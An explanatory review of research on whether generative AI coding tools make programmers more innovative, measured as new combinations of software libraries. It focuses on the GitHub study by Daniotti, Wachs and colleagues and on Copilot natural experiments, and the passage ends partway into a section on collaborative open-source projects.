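# Generative AI, individual innovation and new combinations of knowledge: the evidence from real work

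## New combinations of knowledge and how they are measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other material in response to a written request. It reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then some programmers were already using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. Much of the research on these tools at work concerns how fast people finish tasks and how many they finish.

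Generative AI may only help people make more of the same things, or it may make them more innovative, leading them to make things they would not otherwise have made. A programmer who finishes ten routine web pages in the time that eight used to take is more productive. But a count of finished pages would not show that a programmer had, for the first time, built a page that analyses customers' comments and plots them on a map. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a field study of about 160,000 programmers by Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues, links AI use to new combinations of software tools, though only among experienced developers. To judge this result, readers need to know what a combination is, why economists treat new ones as a sign of innovation, and what kind of comparison the link is based on.

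### Innovation as recombination

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Development*, published in English in 1934. "To produce means to combine materials and forces within our reach," he wrote, and to innovate means to combine them differently. His five cases were a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new way of organising an industry. A new method need not rest on a scientific discovery, and most of what goes into a new combination is already in use somewhere else.

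Schumpeter did not count a change as a new combination if it grew out of the old way by small steps. However many mail coaches you add, he remarked, "you will never get a railway thereby". Later statistics have mostly dropped this condition and count a combination the first time it occurs, even if the step is small, so a new combination in the data is usually a much smaller change than the railway was.

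Researchers can use patents to measure new combinations of knowledge. The US Patent Office describes the novelty in each patent with one or more codes from a list of about 161,000 technologies. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, used these codes to follow American invention from 1790 to 2010. Of the patents in that period, 77% have at least two codes. Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes grew together. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept growing in step with patents, at roughly 60 for every 100 patents. The other 40 had the same set of codes as an earlier patent. This evidence suggests that invention has long consisted mainly of combining existing technologies in new ways.

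New combinations are not necessarily good ones. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, also used patents, treating their technical categories as components and the citations a patent later receives as a sign of its usefulness. Inventors who tried new components and new combinations produced less useful inventions on average, but their results varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs. The average seems to go the other way in science. Pelletier and Wirtz (2023), in *Sails and Anchors*, cite evidence that highly novel papers receive more citations on average, again with more uncertainty. If AI does push people towards new combinations, the typical result could get worse even as the chance of something important rises.

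The best-known study of combinations in science, *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013), examined which journals were cited together in each of 17.9 million papers. Uzzi et al. compared how often each pair of journals occurred with how often it would occur by chance. They estimated the chance figure by randomly shuffling the citation links between papers while keeping fixed the number of citations each paper gave and received. They expressed the difference as a z score, the number of standard deviations between the actual and expected counts. In 1980, the journals *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* had a score of 21.55, a conventional pairing, while *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* had a score of −17.67, an unusual one.

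Each paper has a distribution of scores, which Uzzi et al. summarised with two numbers. The median shows how conventional the paper's reference pairings typically are, and the tenth percentile shows whether the paper also contains some unusual pairings. They then asked which papers reached the top 5% by citations.

| Bulk of the references | Some unusual pairings? | Papers in the top 5% by citations, per 100 |
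|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Yes | 9.11 |
| Highly conventional | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | No | 2.05 |

The most cited papers drew mostly on familiar combinations of knowledge and included a few unfamiliar ones. This is a correlation, and citations are only a rough guide to value, but the pattern held across decades and in most fields. It doesn't support the idea that more novelty is always better.

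A pairing can also be rare without being new. Wang and colleagues, in a 2017 study that *SC4ANM* (2025) summarises, instead counted only journal pairs that appeared together for the first time. Most research on software applies this stricter test, as do the definitions below.

### Counting combinations in software

Software suits this kind of counting because a program's code shows which libraries it combines. A library is a ready-made package of code that adds a function, such as drawing charts or analysing text, and programmers have to write a line that imports each one they use.

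Suppose a programmer has used 10 libraries. Each can be paired with 9 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice, so there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs. An eleventh library can be paired with each of the first 10, which raises the total to 55. In general, *n* libraries give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the next library adds *n* more.

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of libraries. Learning one new library also opens more possible pairs to a person who already knows many, 40 for someone who knows 40 libraries and 5 for someone who knows 5. A study counts only the pairs that appear together in actual code, but this difference is still a reason for some care when a measure based on pairs shows larger gains for experienced people.

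Mészáros and Wachs (2024), in *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, applied this method to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and answers, often with code. They extracted the imports from posts in 12 programming languages over about 15 years. A library counts as new in its language the first time it appears in a post, and a pair counts as new the first time its two libraries appear together. In their toy example of how the two counts can differ, one post imports libraries A and B, a later one imports B and C, and a third imports A and C. The posts introduce two, one and zero new libraries, respectively, but each introduces one new pair.

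The real data show the same pattern. In all 12 languages, new libraries appeared at a declining rate per post, while new pairs kept appearing at a nearly constant rate. The 4,366 libraries in the Python data allow about 9.5 million pairs, which left many new pairs possible even though the most popular 7% of libraries account for 90% of all imports. The result closely matches the one for patents, although the methods differ slightly. Youn and colleagues counted each whole set of codes as one combination, while Mészáros and Wachs counted pairs.

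I would not rely too heavily on any single count from these data. Code in posts is often a fragment, and about 15% of the supposed Python libraries did not match any real one. Mészáros and Wachs removed some of this noise by dropping libraries with fewer than 10 imports. A pair's first appearance on Stack Overflow is also only a signal that someone is using it, since the same pair may have existed for years in a company's private code.

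Most surprisingly, Mészáros and Wachs found that people with 1 to 10 earlier posts in a language were about four times as likely as people with 101 to 1,000 to post a new library, and about three times as likely to post a new pair. The pattern held when they counted only libraries and pairs that became widely used. But people who are new to posting about a language may well have programmed for many years.

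If new combinations arrive in proportion to activity, more activity brings more of them without anybody becoming more inventive. At the rate in the patent data, 100 patents yield about 60 new combinations and 200 yield about 120. So if AI helps people write 10% more code and the number of new combinations also rises by 10%, people are probably just doing more of the same kind of work. New combinations growing faster than output would be evidence of a change in what people make. A count of new combinations cannot distinguish these cases without a measure of output.

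Measuring novelty by library imports also does not show whether a combination is useful. Pelletier and Wirtz note that the standard definition of creativity requires effectiveness as well as novelty. Importing two libraries that don't belong together scores the same as importing two that work very well together. Researchers have also not settled on one measure of novelty. *NoveltyScope* (2026) cites a test by Liu and Zhai in which existing measures for scientific papers did not consistently meet a set of basic requirements.

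### New to the person, new to the world, and collective diversity

Novelty always depends on a comparison. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, point out that no complete record of human knowledge exists, so almost every measure captures novelty only against some limited body of earlier work. Studies of generative AI use at least two such bodies of work for comparison, and some measure something other than novelty.

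A combination is new to the person if they have not used it before, even if others have. It is new to the world if it does not appear earlier in the data a study covers, such as a body of public code. Collective diversity is how much the outputs of different people differ from one another, so it describes a set of works, while novelty describes a single work. A fall in collective diversity is called homogenisation. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether AI enriches or impoverishes culture comes from confusing novelty with diversity.

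A hypothetical example of three programmers shows how far measures of new combinations can diverge. Last month, each programmer worked with a familiar pair of libraries. This month, all three asked the same AI assistant for an idea, and it suggested nearly the same one to each.

| Programmer | Last month | This month, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | tables + charts | text analysis + charts |
| Ben | web pages + text analysis | text analysis + charts |
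| Chloe | games + sound | text analysis + charts |

Combinations new to the person rose from zero to three, because none of the three programmers had joined text analysis with charts before. Combinations new to the world stayed at zero, since many other programmers have drawn charts of word counts. Collective diversity fell, because the three programmers made three different things last month and all made the same thing this month. If nobody had ever combined text analysis with charts, the first of the three to do so would have added one combination new to the world, but diversity would have fallen just as far.

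The period a study covers matters too. Over the two months combined, the group used four different pairs instead of three, so its total repertoire grew even though its current work became more alike. A group's work can also easily be diverse without being new. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had each stuck to their habits, their work would have stayed as varied as before, but nobody would have tried anything new.

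In an early version of the GitHub study, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) found that AI use was associated with more library combinations that were new to the world. They took this to contradict an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI made individual work more creative but reduced collective diversity. The two results are compatible because new combinations and collective diversity are different things. Programmers could be adding combinations that nobody had used while most of their code grows more alike.

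### What different kinds of study can establish

Even a perfect measure of new combinations only describes what people did. To say that AI caused it, a researcher needs an estimate of what the same people would have done without AI. There are three common ways to get one.

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the tool by chance, so the groups differ in talent, motivation and difficulty of work only by luck. The difference in their average results estimates the effect of receiving the tool. A field experiment does this in people's normal work. Its estimate is the most trustworthy of the three for the people and weeks it covers. But experiments tend to be short, and people's habits may change over years. Collective effects are also hard to measure this way, because people in the comparison group may pick up ideas from colleagues who have the tool.

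A natural experiment uses an event outside people's control in place of random assignment. The usual example in software is the staggered launch of GitHub Copilot, which gave some programmers access before others. Researchers compare changes in the early group with changes in the late group over the same months. This works if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the launch. Nobody can observe that directly, but similar trends before the launch make it more believable. The method covers far more people than most experiments, and over longer periods.

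The third approach compares the same person at times when they use AI more and times when they use it less. This controls for everything about the person that stays constant, such as talent or education, and with enough people a researcher can also control for changes that affect everyone in a given quarter. It doesn't control for other things that change for that person at the same time as their AI use. For example, a programmer who moves to a project in an unfamiliar field will probably need new libraries and will probably ask an AI about them. AI use and new combinations then rise together in the data, although the project caused both.

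Researchers often add a placebo test, which runs the same analysis on years before generative AI tools existed. Daniotti and colleagues did this because their software for detecting AI-written code sometimes flags human code by mistake. The test can show whether those mistakes are correlated with a programmer's output. It cannot rule out that a new project led a programmer both to use AI and to produce different output, because programmers had no AI to use in those years.

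Before-and-after comparisons of whole groups are weaker still, because a change may have begun before AI arrived. Youngblood and colleagues cite an analysis of four centuries of games of Go in which the diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s and then fell as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones. This decline began long before the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so someone comparing games from before and after that match could wrongly blame AI for less varied openings.

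Another complication is that experiments and natural experiments usually measure the effect of having access to a tool, not the effect of using it. Suppose a company gives licences to 100 randomly chosen programmers and 40 of them ever use the tool. If each of the 40 makes 5 additional new combinations in a quarter, the group average rises by only 2. A manager deciding whether to buy licences needs to know the average increase of 2, while the 5 is closer to what a programmer needs to know when deciding whether to use the tool. Dividing 2 by 0.4, the share who used the tool, recovers the 5, provided the licence did nothing for the people who ignored it. Comparing the 40 users directly with the 60 others would be a mistake, because the users chose to use the tool and may already have been more curious.

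People with access to AI also differ in how much they use it, from asking for help once a month to having it write half their code. Daniotti and colleagues estimated the share of each programmer's code that AI wrote, which captures how heavily each one uses it, but these shares were not randomly assigned.

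## AI use and new combinations of software libraries on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Each saved change, called a commit, records the date and the account that made it, and anyone can read the full history of a public project. Researchers can follow what thousands of people wrote over many years. The history doesn't show whether a person used AI, so Daniotti and colleagues (2026) had to estimate this from the code before they could study what changed with AI use.

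The study covers the commits that 100,097 people with a US location on GitHub made between 2019 and the end of 2024 to open-source projects written in Python, whose code anyone may read and reuse. To compare countries, it also includes a random 2,000 developers per year from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia, 60,000 in all. The results on output and new combinations come only from the US group.

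### Detecting AI-written code

Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new items into categories. Their examples were Python functions, self-contained blocks of code that each do one job.

Human examples were easy to find because capable AI coding tools did not exist in 2018, so people must have written that year's functions. But programming style changes over time, and a classifier whose human examples all came from 2018 might learn to recognise recent code instead of AI code. Daniotti and colleagues therefore added human-written functions dated 2022 and 2024 from HumanEval, a family of datasets that other researchers had built to test AI coding. They reported a total of about 4,000 human functions in their 2025 preprint.

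The researchers made the AI examples themselves. They asked one language model to describe in English what each human-written function does, takes in and returns, then asked a second model to write code from that description. Each copy does the same job as its original, so the classifier can't separate the two groups by subject and has to rely on how the code is written. Using one model for both steps could have made the copies too similar to the originals. According to the preprint, the copies were written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, all from OpenAI.

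The classifier uses GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, to turn each function into a list of numbers that reflects its words and symbols, its comments and how values pass between variables. A final layer turns these numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. Daniotti and colleagues trained the whole system on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%.

The classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 on the test examples, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen AI-written function higher than a randomly chosen human-written one 96% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than chance.

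Real code is harder to classify than these examples because people edit what a model gives them, and new models write differently from old ones. Daniotti and colleagues also tested the classifier on code from real chatbot conversations and on code from models released after the period their data cover. The replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), list the newer models as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and o3. The classifier still worked, though somewhat less accurately, and retraining it on the newer models' code improved it.

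They then ran the classifier on 5 million functions. In the preprint, they kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, so a small repair to an old function did not count as new code.

### From the detected share to the AI share

The share of functions that the classifier flags is not the share that AI wrote, because the classifier makes mistakes in both directions. Daniotti and colleagues corrected for this. Let *d* be the share of functions flagged, *t* the true positive rate (the share of AI-written functions that the classifier flags), *f* the false positive rate (the share of human-written functions that it flags by mistake) and *y* the true AI share. The flagged functions consist of correctly flagged AI code and wrongly flagged human code:

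*d* = *t* × *y* + *f* × (1 − *y*)

Solving for the true share gives:

*y* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose, with made-up rates, that the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 34 of 100 functions, the estimated AI share is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30. At that share, 30 AI-written functions produce 27 flags and 70 human-written functions produce 7, which gives the total of 34.

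The correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates, which come from the constructed examples. If the classifier caught 80% of AI-written functions in everyday code instead of 90%, the same 34 flags would mean an AI share of 34%. Reassuringly, the estimated US share was about zero in 2020, before the tools arrived, and jumped soon after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Vienna institute where the four researchers work, the US share rose from around 5% in 2022 to 29% by the end of 2024, ahead of France and Germany (23% to 24%), India (20%), Russia (15%) and China (12%).

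Estimating one person's AI share is much harder than estimating a country's. Daniotti and colleagues put each person's functions in order of date and took a moving average, using windows of eight functions in the preprint's main analysis. They then gave each commit the share from the nearest window in time, which let them include commits that contain no complete function. With only eight functions per window and the made-up error rates above, estimates for a programmer whose true AI share is 30% would scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.

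### Comparing each developer with themselves

To link AI use to output, Daniotti and colleagues counted what each person did in each quarter and estimated this equation:

log(*N* + 1) = *b* × AI share + person effect + quarter effect

*N* is the number of commits, or of new combinations of libraries, that a person made in the quarter. The equation uses *N* + 1 because zero has no logarithm. The person effect controls for whatever stays constant about a developer, and the quarter effect for whatever changes for everybody at once. The coefficient *b* is then positive if people tend to make more commits or new combinations than usual, for them and for that quarter, when their AI share is also higher than usual.

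Because the left side is a logarithm, going from an AI share of 0 to 29% multiplies *N* + 1 by *e* to the power 0.29 × *b*. If *b* is 0.122, the exponent is about 0.035 and *N* + 1 is multiplied by 1.036, a rise of 3.6%. For coefficients this small, 29% of *b* is close to the exact percentage rise.

Because the headline percentages apply to *N* + 1 rather than *N*, they understate the proportional change for developers who make few new combinations. A 2.7% rise in *N* + 1 gives about 1.1 extra combinations to a developer who would otherwise have made 40, an increase close to 2.7%. A developer who would have made 2 gets 0.08 extra, an increase of 4%.

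To count new combinations, Daniotti and colleagues used those they observed in 2019 as the initial stock in their preprint, for each person and for the data as a whole, and updated it every quarter. Some combinations counted as new must already have been familiar to the developer, who may have used the same libraries together in 2016 or in an employer's private code.

### More commits and more new combinations, among experienced developers

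Daniotti and colleagues estimated that, at an AI share of 29%, US developers made 3.6% more commits per quarter than they would have without AI. The increase is unlikely to be entirely due to AI leading people to save the same work in smaller pieces, because the estimate was about the same for commits that changed several files and for commits that added new libraries.

New combinations of libraries rose by an estimated 2.7%. *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), an article from Corvinus University of Budapest, the university of co-author Johannes Wachs, describes these as combinations of libraries that the developers had not used together before, so they are new to the person. The effect is small. A developer who would otherwise have tried 40 new combinations in a quarter would try about 41.

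These averages combine developers whose results differed greatly by experience. Among the developers whom Daniotti and colleagues call senior-level, an AI share of 29% was associated with 6.2% more commits. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain. The growth in new libraries and combinations also occurred almost entirely among senior-level developers.

In 2024, AI wrote about 37% of the code of people who had just joined GitHub and 27% of the code of the most experienced developers. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues noted that heavier use by less experienced programmers would, other things equal, narrow their productivity gap with senior ones. They reached the opposite view after splitting the results by experience, and Wachs told Corvinus University, "The gap is widening, not closing." Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced people are quicker to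 interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

There are several reasons not to read the split too literally:

- Experience means years since a person's first recorded activity on GitHub. A professional with 20 years of work behind them who joined last year counts as a beginner. Daniotti and colleagues do not give, in the article itself, the number of years that makes someone senior-level.
- AI use falls only gradually with experience. In the preprint, developers with four years on GitHub had an AI share about 3 percentage points lower than the newest users, and those with 13 or more years about 10 points lower. Years of experience explained less than 1% of the variation in AI share between people.
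- A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not prove that the groups differ. The effect among beginners may be small and positive but too noisy to detect.
- The stock of known combinations starts out empty for someone who joins GitHub in 2022. Nearly everything such a person does is new at first, with or without AI, and firsts become rarer as the stock fills. If the person's AI use grows over the same months, the estimated effect on new combinations will come out too low.

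The last point applies much more to new combinations than to commits, and the gap between the groups also appears in commits. So I would guess the difference in output is real, but I am less sure about the difference in novelty.

### Checks on the result

AI tools sometimes suggest obscure libraries, or substitutes that do the same thing as a familiar library. Either would create new combinations without giving the program any new ability. Daniotti and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 5,000 most common libraries, and the findings did not change much. They also sorted libraries into 124 broad categories and counted combinations of categories. This count rises when a developer first combines a charting library with a database library, but not when they swap one charting library for another. The results were again similar, which is good evidence that developers were adding kinds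 of functionality they had not combined before.

The preprint's placebo test is less convincing. Daniotti and colleagues treated any AI use that the classifier detected in data up to 2021 as a false alarm. They found no statistically significant link between these false alarms and output or new combinations, but the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.22.

But a test can also come out insignificant because it has too little data. The placebo estimate for combinations new to the person was 0.066 (standard error 0.045), compared with 0.108 in the full data. The 95% confidence interval for the placebo estimate runs from about −0.02 to 0.15, so the placebo data are also consistent with an effect as large as the main one. False alarms could produce such an effect if, for example, people write tidier, more heavily commented code when they try an unfamiliar library and the classifier mistakes that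 code for AI's. For commits, the placebo estimate was negative (−0.108, standard error 0.086), so there is less reason to worry that false alarms inflate the result on output.

Random mistakes in measuring AI use, by contrast, make the estimates too small. If classifier noise alone raises a developer's measured share from 10% to 40%, the developer's output doesn't change, so this false jump pulls *b* towards zero.

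Daniotti and colleagues tested for this by averaging over more functions at a time. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a window of 20 functions has about 37% less noise than a window of 8. Among developers with enough functions for the widest window, wider windows gave larger estimated effects on commits, combinations new to the person and combinations new to the world. In the published article, correcting for measurement error raised the estimates substantially, and Daniotti and colleagues conclude that their figures are probably lower bounds.

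That is right about the strength of the association, but not necessarily about the effect of AI. If new projects lead people both to use AI and to import new libraries, they account for part of the association, and removing the noise makes that part larger too.

### From the preprint to the published article

Between the preprint of 2025 and the article in *Science*, the dataset shrank and several numbers moved.

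| | Preprint (2025) | Published article (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits analysed | 80 million | over 30 million |
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| US AI share, end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |
| AI share, newest and most experienced users | 41% and 28% | 37% and 27% |
| Change in commits | +2.4% | +3.6% |
| Change in new combinations | +3.5% | +2.7% |

Both versions of the study show small gains in output and in new combinations of libraries. But between versions, the estimate for commits rose by half, while the estimate for new combinations fell by about a quarter. Changes this large are a reason not to rely much on the exact figures.

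The preprint also covers novelty in more detail, and the next table gives its coefficients. The last column converts them into the change at an AI share of 30%. For commits and new combinations, this change is slightly smaller than the 2.4% and 3.5% in the preprint's text.

| Count per person and quarter | *b* | Standard error | Change at 30% AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.073 | 0.014 | +2.2% |
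| Different libraries used | 0.111 | 0.019 | +3.4% |
| Different combinations used | 0.063 | 0.016 | +1.9% |
| Libraries new to the person | 0.070 | 0.027 | +2.1% |
| Combinations new to the person | 0.108 | 0.032 | +3.3% |
| Combinations new to the world | 0.098 | 0.029 | +3.0% |
| Libraries new to the world | 0.018 | 0.014 | +0.5%, not significant |

When people used more AI, they were more often the first in the data to combine particular libraries, but not measurably more often the first to use a library. This is consistent with the view of innovation as recombination. It may also be because the models were trained on existing code, which contains many examples of established libraries and few or none of a library released last month, though Daniotti and colleagues did not test that explanation.

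The preprint presented its result on combinations new to the world as contradicting Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The published article still cites that experiment as support for the gain to individuals, but no longer claims a contradiction. Its main text also has no estimate for combinations new to the world, although the replication files contain counts of them.

Dropping the claim was sensible because the equation cannot detect a loss of collective diversity. If AI made all developers' code more alike over the same months, the quarter effect would absorb the change, as it does any change that affects everyone at once. To study collective diversity, researchers would have to test whether the libraries that different developers use overlapped more over time.

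### Did novelty rise faster than output?

More activity brings more new combinations even if nobody becomes more inventive, so greater inventiveness would require new combinations to grow faster than commits. In the published article, commits rose by 3.6% and new combinations by 2.7%, which implies about 0.9% fewer new combinations per commit. In the preprint, commits rose by 2.4% and new combinations by 3.5%, which implies about 1.1% more per commit.

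Neither difference is large enough to mean much. In the preprint, the coefficient for combinations new to the person exceeds the one for commits by 0.035. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would also be about 0.035, so the gap could easily arise by chance. The two regressions also use different data, with 287,110 observations for commits and 103,784 for new combinations. And because of the added 1, a given percentage represents a slightly larger relative change for a rare event than for a common one, which could close or reverse the gap in the published figures.

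Two other results suggest that novelty grew roughly in line with output. In the published article, commits that added new libraries rose by 3.6%, the same as commits overall, so the mix of work did not shift towards adding functionality. In the preprint, libraries new to the person rose about as much as commits, with coefficients of 0.070 and 0.073 respectively.

The preprint's figure could be larger for new combinations (0.108) than for new libraries (0.070) because the number of possible pairs can grow faster than the number of libraries. Suppose a developer adds 11 new libraries in a quarter instead of 10, a rise of 10%. If the developer knew no libraries before, the number of possible new pairs rises from 45 to 55, or 22%. If the developer already knew a thousand, it rises by about 10%. Possible new pairs therefore grow between one and about two times as fast as new libraries, and the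 preprint's ratio of about 1.5 lies in that range. The arithmetic is exact only for pairs, and some combinations in the study may contain more than two libraries, since *Data from* lists "pairs" and "combos" as separate counts.

Keeping pace could itself be an achievement. The more combinations developers have tried, the less likely each further commit should be to contain a new one. If so, someone who simply did 3.6% more of the same work would make fewer than 3.6% more new combinations, and a rise of 2.7% might be about what you would expect, or slightly better. A direct test would compare quarters with the same number of commits but different AI shares to see whether those with more AI contain more new combinations. Daniotti and colleagues report no such test in the article.

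The paper describes increased experimentation with new libraries as one of its most surprising findings about the effects of AI. Experienced developers tried more new combinations in total when they used more AI, but the evidence does not show that a typical piece of their work became more novel.

### Limits of the evidence

Nobody assigned AI use at random. In the abstract, Daniotti and colleagues write that output "consequently increased" by 3.6%, but in the preprint they called their design "not optimized for identifying causal effects". The estimate would be too high if new projects called for both AI help and unfamiliar libraries, or if developers turned to AI to get through busy quarters. It could also be too low if people use AI mostly for routine code and write the unusual parts themselves, because the quarters with the most AI use would then be the ones with the most routine work.

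The estimates for commits are smaller than those from randomised and natural experiments on coding tools. Daniotti and colleagues looked for threshold effects that might explain the difference, such as benefits that appear only above a certain level of use, and found little evidence of them. They think measurement error is a more promising explanation, and add that other studies may have covered different kinds of developers.

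The classifier also detects only code that AI wrote, so a developer who asks a chatbot which libraries could turn customer comments into a map, and then writes the program by hand, has an AI share of zero. This matters more for new combinations than for commits, because such advice may be how AI leads people to unfamiliar tools. Wachs told the Complexity Science Hub that the results suggest AI speeds up learning, but the data show only that a library appears in a person's code, not that the person has learned to use it.

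The sample consists of open-source Python code. Daniotti and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because most commercial software depends on open-source code, and they note that their estimated AI share of US code, 29%, is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have reported for their own code. This similarity supports their estimate of how much people use AI, but it is weak evidence that the link between AI use and new combinations would hold inside a company, where a manager may decide which libraries programmers can use.

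Daniotti and colleagues did not measure code quality, which they leave to future research, so their estimate of economic value assumes that the additional commits are worthwhile. They estimate that the US spends $637 billion to $1,063 billion a year on wages for coding, and 3.6% of that is $23 billion to $38 billion. They did not estimate the value of the new combinations.

The data end in December 2024, so they mostly describe AI that completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents, which write and edit code over many steps, may have different effects. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined 718 firms and found that both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

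## Coding tools, new functionality and released software

Among experienced developers on GitHub, new combinations of libraries rose with AI use, but only about as much as output did. Library imports are only one sign of novelty. Programmers can also use the time that AI saves to add features, start projects or finish software they would not otherwise have released. Other researchers have measured these outcomes, mostly for the early version of GitHub Copilot, which was an autocomplete tool. The evidence on coding agents is newer and covers different outcomes.

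### Python and R after the launch of Copilot

When GitHub made Copilot available in code editors in October 2021, it supported Python but not R, a language people use mainly for data analysis, although the underlying model could also write R. According to Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, GitHub left R out for business reasons such as licensing and customer support, so the decision was unrelated to how R projects were doing.

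The study paired 1,187 Python packages with 1,187 R packages that had been similarly active before the launch. It followed both groups until late 2022, when ChatGPT gave R programmers an assistant too. The estimate is the change in the Python packages minus the change in the R packages.

By this measure, Python packages gained 6.8 commits per quarter, a 40% rise from their average of 17.2 before the launch. Two other ways of making the same comparison gave rises of 32% and 28%.

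Python might have pulled ahead of R anyway, for example because of growing interest in machine learning, so Yeverechyahu and colleagues also compared the Python packages with their own record from 2016 to 2018. The estimated rise was 20% to 27%, below the range from the comparison with R.

They also found the same patterns when they repeated the study with Rust, which they list as supported, and Haskell, which was not. However, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), a study of the same early version of Copilot in Microsoft-owned projects, lists only Python, JavaScript, Ruby, TypeScript and Go as supported languages. If Copilot gave Rust no special support, something else may have raised Rust's results above Haskell's.

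### New functions and maintenance

For the question of innovation, the content of the additional commits matters more than their number. Yeverechyahu and colleagues call a contribution substantive if it adds functionality and incremental if it improves something that already exists. In a charting package, for example, making a chart readable in black and white is incremental, while adding a display of confidence intervals is substantive.

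They sorted the commits in two ways. One method counted a commit as substantive if it added more functions than it removed. The other used the language model GPT-4o to sort commits into categories, such as code development and maintenance, based on the message the programmer had attached to each one.

Both kinds of contribution increased, and incremental commits increased significantly more in absolute numbers. But most commits are incremental, so if Copilot raised every kind of work by 40%, incremental commits would increase the most and the mix would stay the same. A shift in the mix would show up as a difference in percentage increases. The table gives two estimates of each percentage increase. One divides the increase by the average number of such commits in the whole sample, and the other is the estimate that Yeverechyahu and colleagues obtained using logarithms.

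| Type of commit | Gain per package and quarter | Gain as % of sample average | Gain in the logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a function | 0.80 | 32% | 20% |
| Adds no function | 6.02 | 45% | 49% |
| Message describes code development | 1.47 | 46% | 21% |
| Message describes maintenance | 2.30 | 36% | 30% |

When commits are sorted by their code, both percentages support a shift towards incremental work. When they are sorted by their messages, the result depends on the calculation. Neither calculation is ideal, because one uses sample averages that include R packages and the quarters after the launch, and the other uses a logarithmic model that needs a constant added to handle quarters without commits, which shrinks the estimate more for rarer types of commit. The shift towards maintenance is plausible but less certain than it appears from the absolute numbers.

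The classification is also somewhat imprecise, because splitting one long function into two adds a function but gives the package no new ability, while building a new feature into an existing function adds no function.

Yeverechyahu and colleagues attribute the tilt toward fixing code over adding features to the context available to the model. The surrounding code helps define a bug and narrow down the possible fixes, but it offers little help with the first step in adding a feature, which is deciding what is worth adding.

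They tested this explanation using an upgrade to Copilot's model in June 2022. Before the upgrade, Copilot added 0.59 function-adding commits and 4.96 other commits per package per quarter. After it, these increases grew by a further 0.35 and 1.76, which widened the gap between them. The gap between maintenance and code development also widened, because only maintenance showed a statistically significant further rise.

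This doesn't show that better models favour routine work, for two reasons. The gain in function-adding commits grew by 58% and the gain in other commits by 36%, so the upgrade did proportionally more for new functions. GitHub also opened Copilot to the general public in June 2022, after a limited preview, and more users could have produced the same change without any improvement in the model.

The sample contains popular Python packages that already existed in 2021, and Yeverechyahu and colleagues dropped those that had gone two years without an update. It therefore also leaves out any entirely new packages that programmers built with Copilot. A shift towards maintenance in established projects could occur even as people start more new ones.

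### How maintainers and teams changed their work

To see how individuals spend their time, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, followed 187,489 developers across projects, week by week, from July 2022 to July 2024. The researchers focused on maintainers, who run open-source projects and spend much of their time answering requests and reviewing other people's code.

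GitHub gave some of these developers free access to Copilot, depending on their place in an internal ranking. Developers just inside the cut-off probably resemble those just outside it in most respects, so a jump in behaviour at the cut-off suggests an effect of free access. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is one of the more credible kinds of natural experiment. Its estimate applies to people near the cut-off, and some of those who missed out may have paid for Copilot themselves, which would make the estimate too small.

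Developers with free access shifted towards coding and away from project management. They worked more on their own and less with others. They also did more of what Hoffmann and colleagues call exploration (trying new things) relative to exploitation (refining familiar ones). The main shifts were larger among developers of lower measured ability.

This may be compatible with the Python and R study's conclusion that language models tilt open-source work towards exploitation, because the two studies measure different things. Hoffmann and colleagues follow individuals, who may move between projects, while Yeverechyahu and colleagues follow a fixed set of packages. Someone who repairs an old package faster and then tries an unfamiliar project would count as more exploratory in one study and more incremental in the other. The tools also differ somewhat, since GitHub added a chat assistant to Copilot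 in 2023, during the period Hoffmann and colleagues cover.

Working alone may save a maintainer time, but most large software needs several people. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024) used GitHub's own records of who used Copilot to study whole projects with at least three developers. The treated projects had Copilot users working in one of the few code editors that supported it. The comparison projects used other editors and no Copilot.

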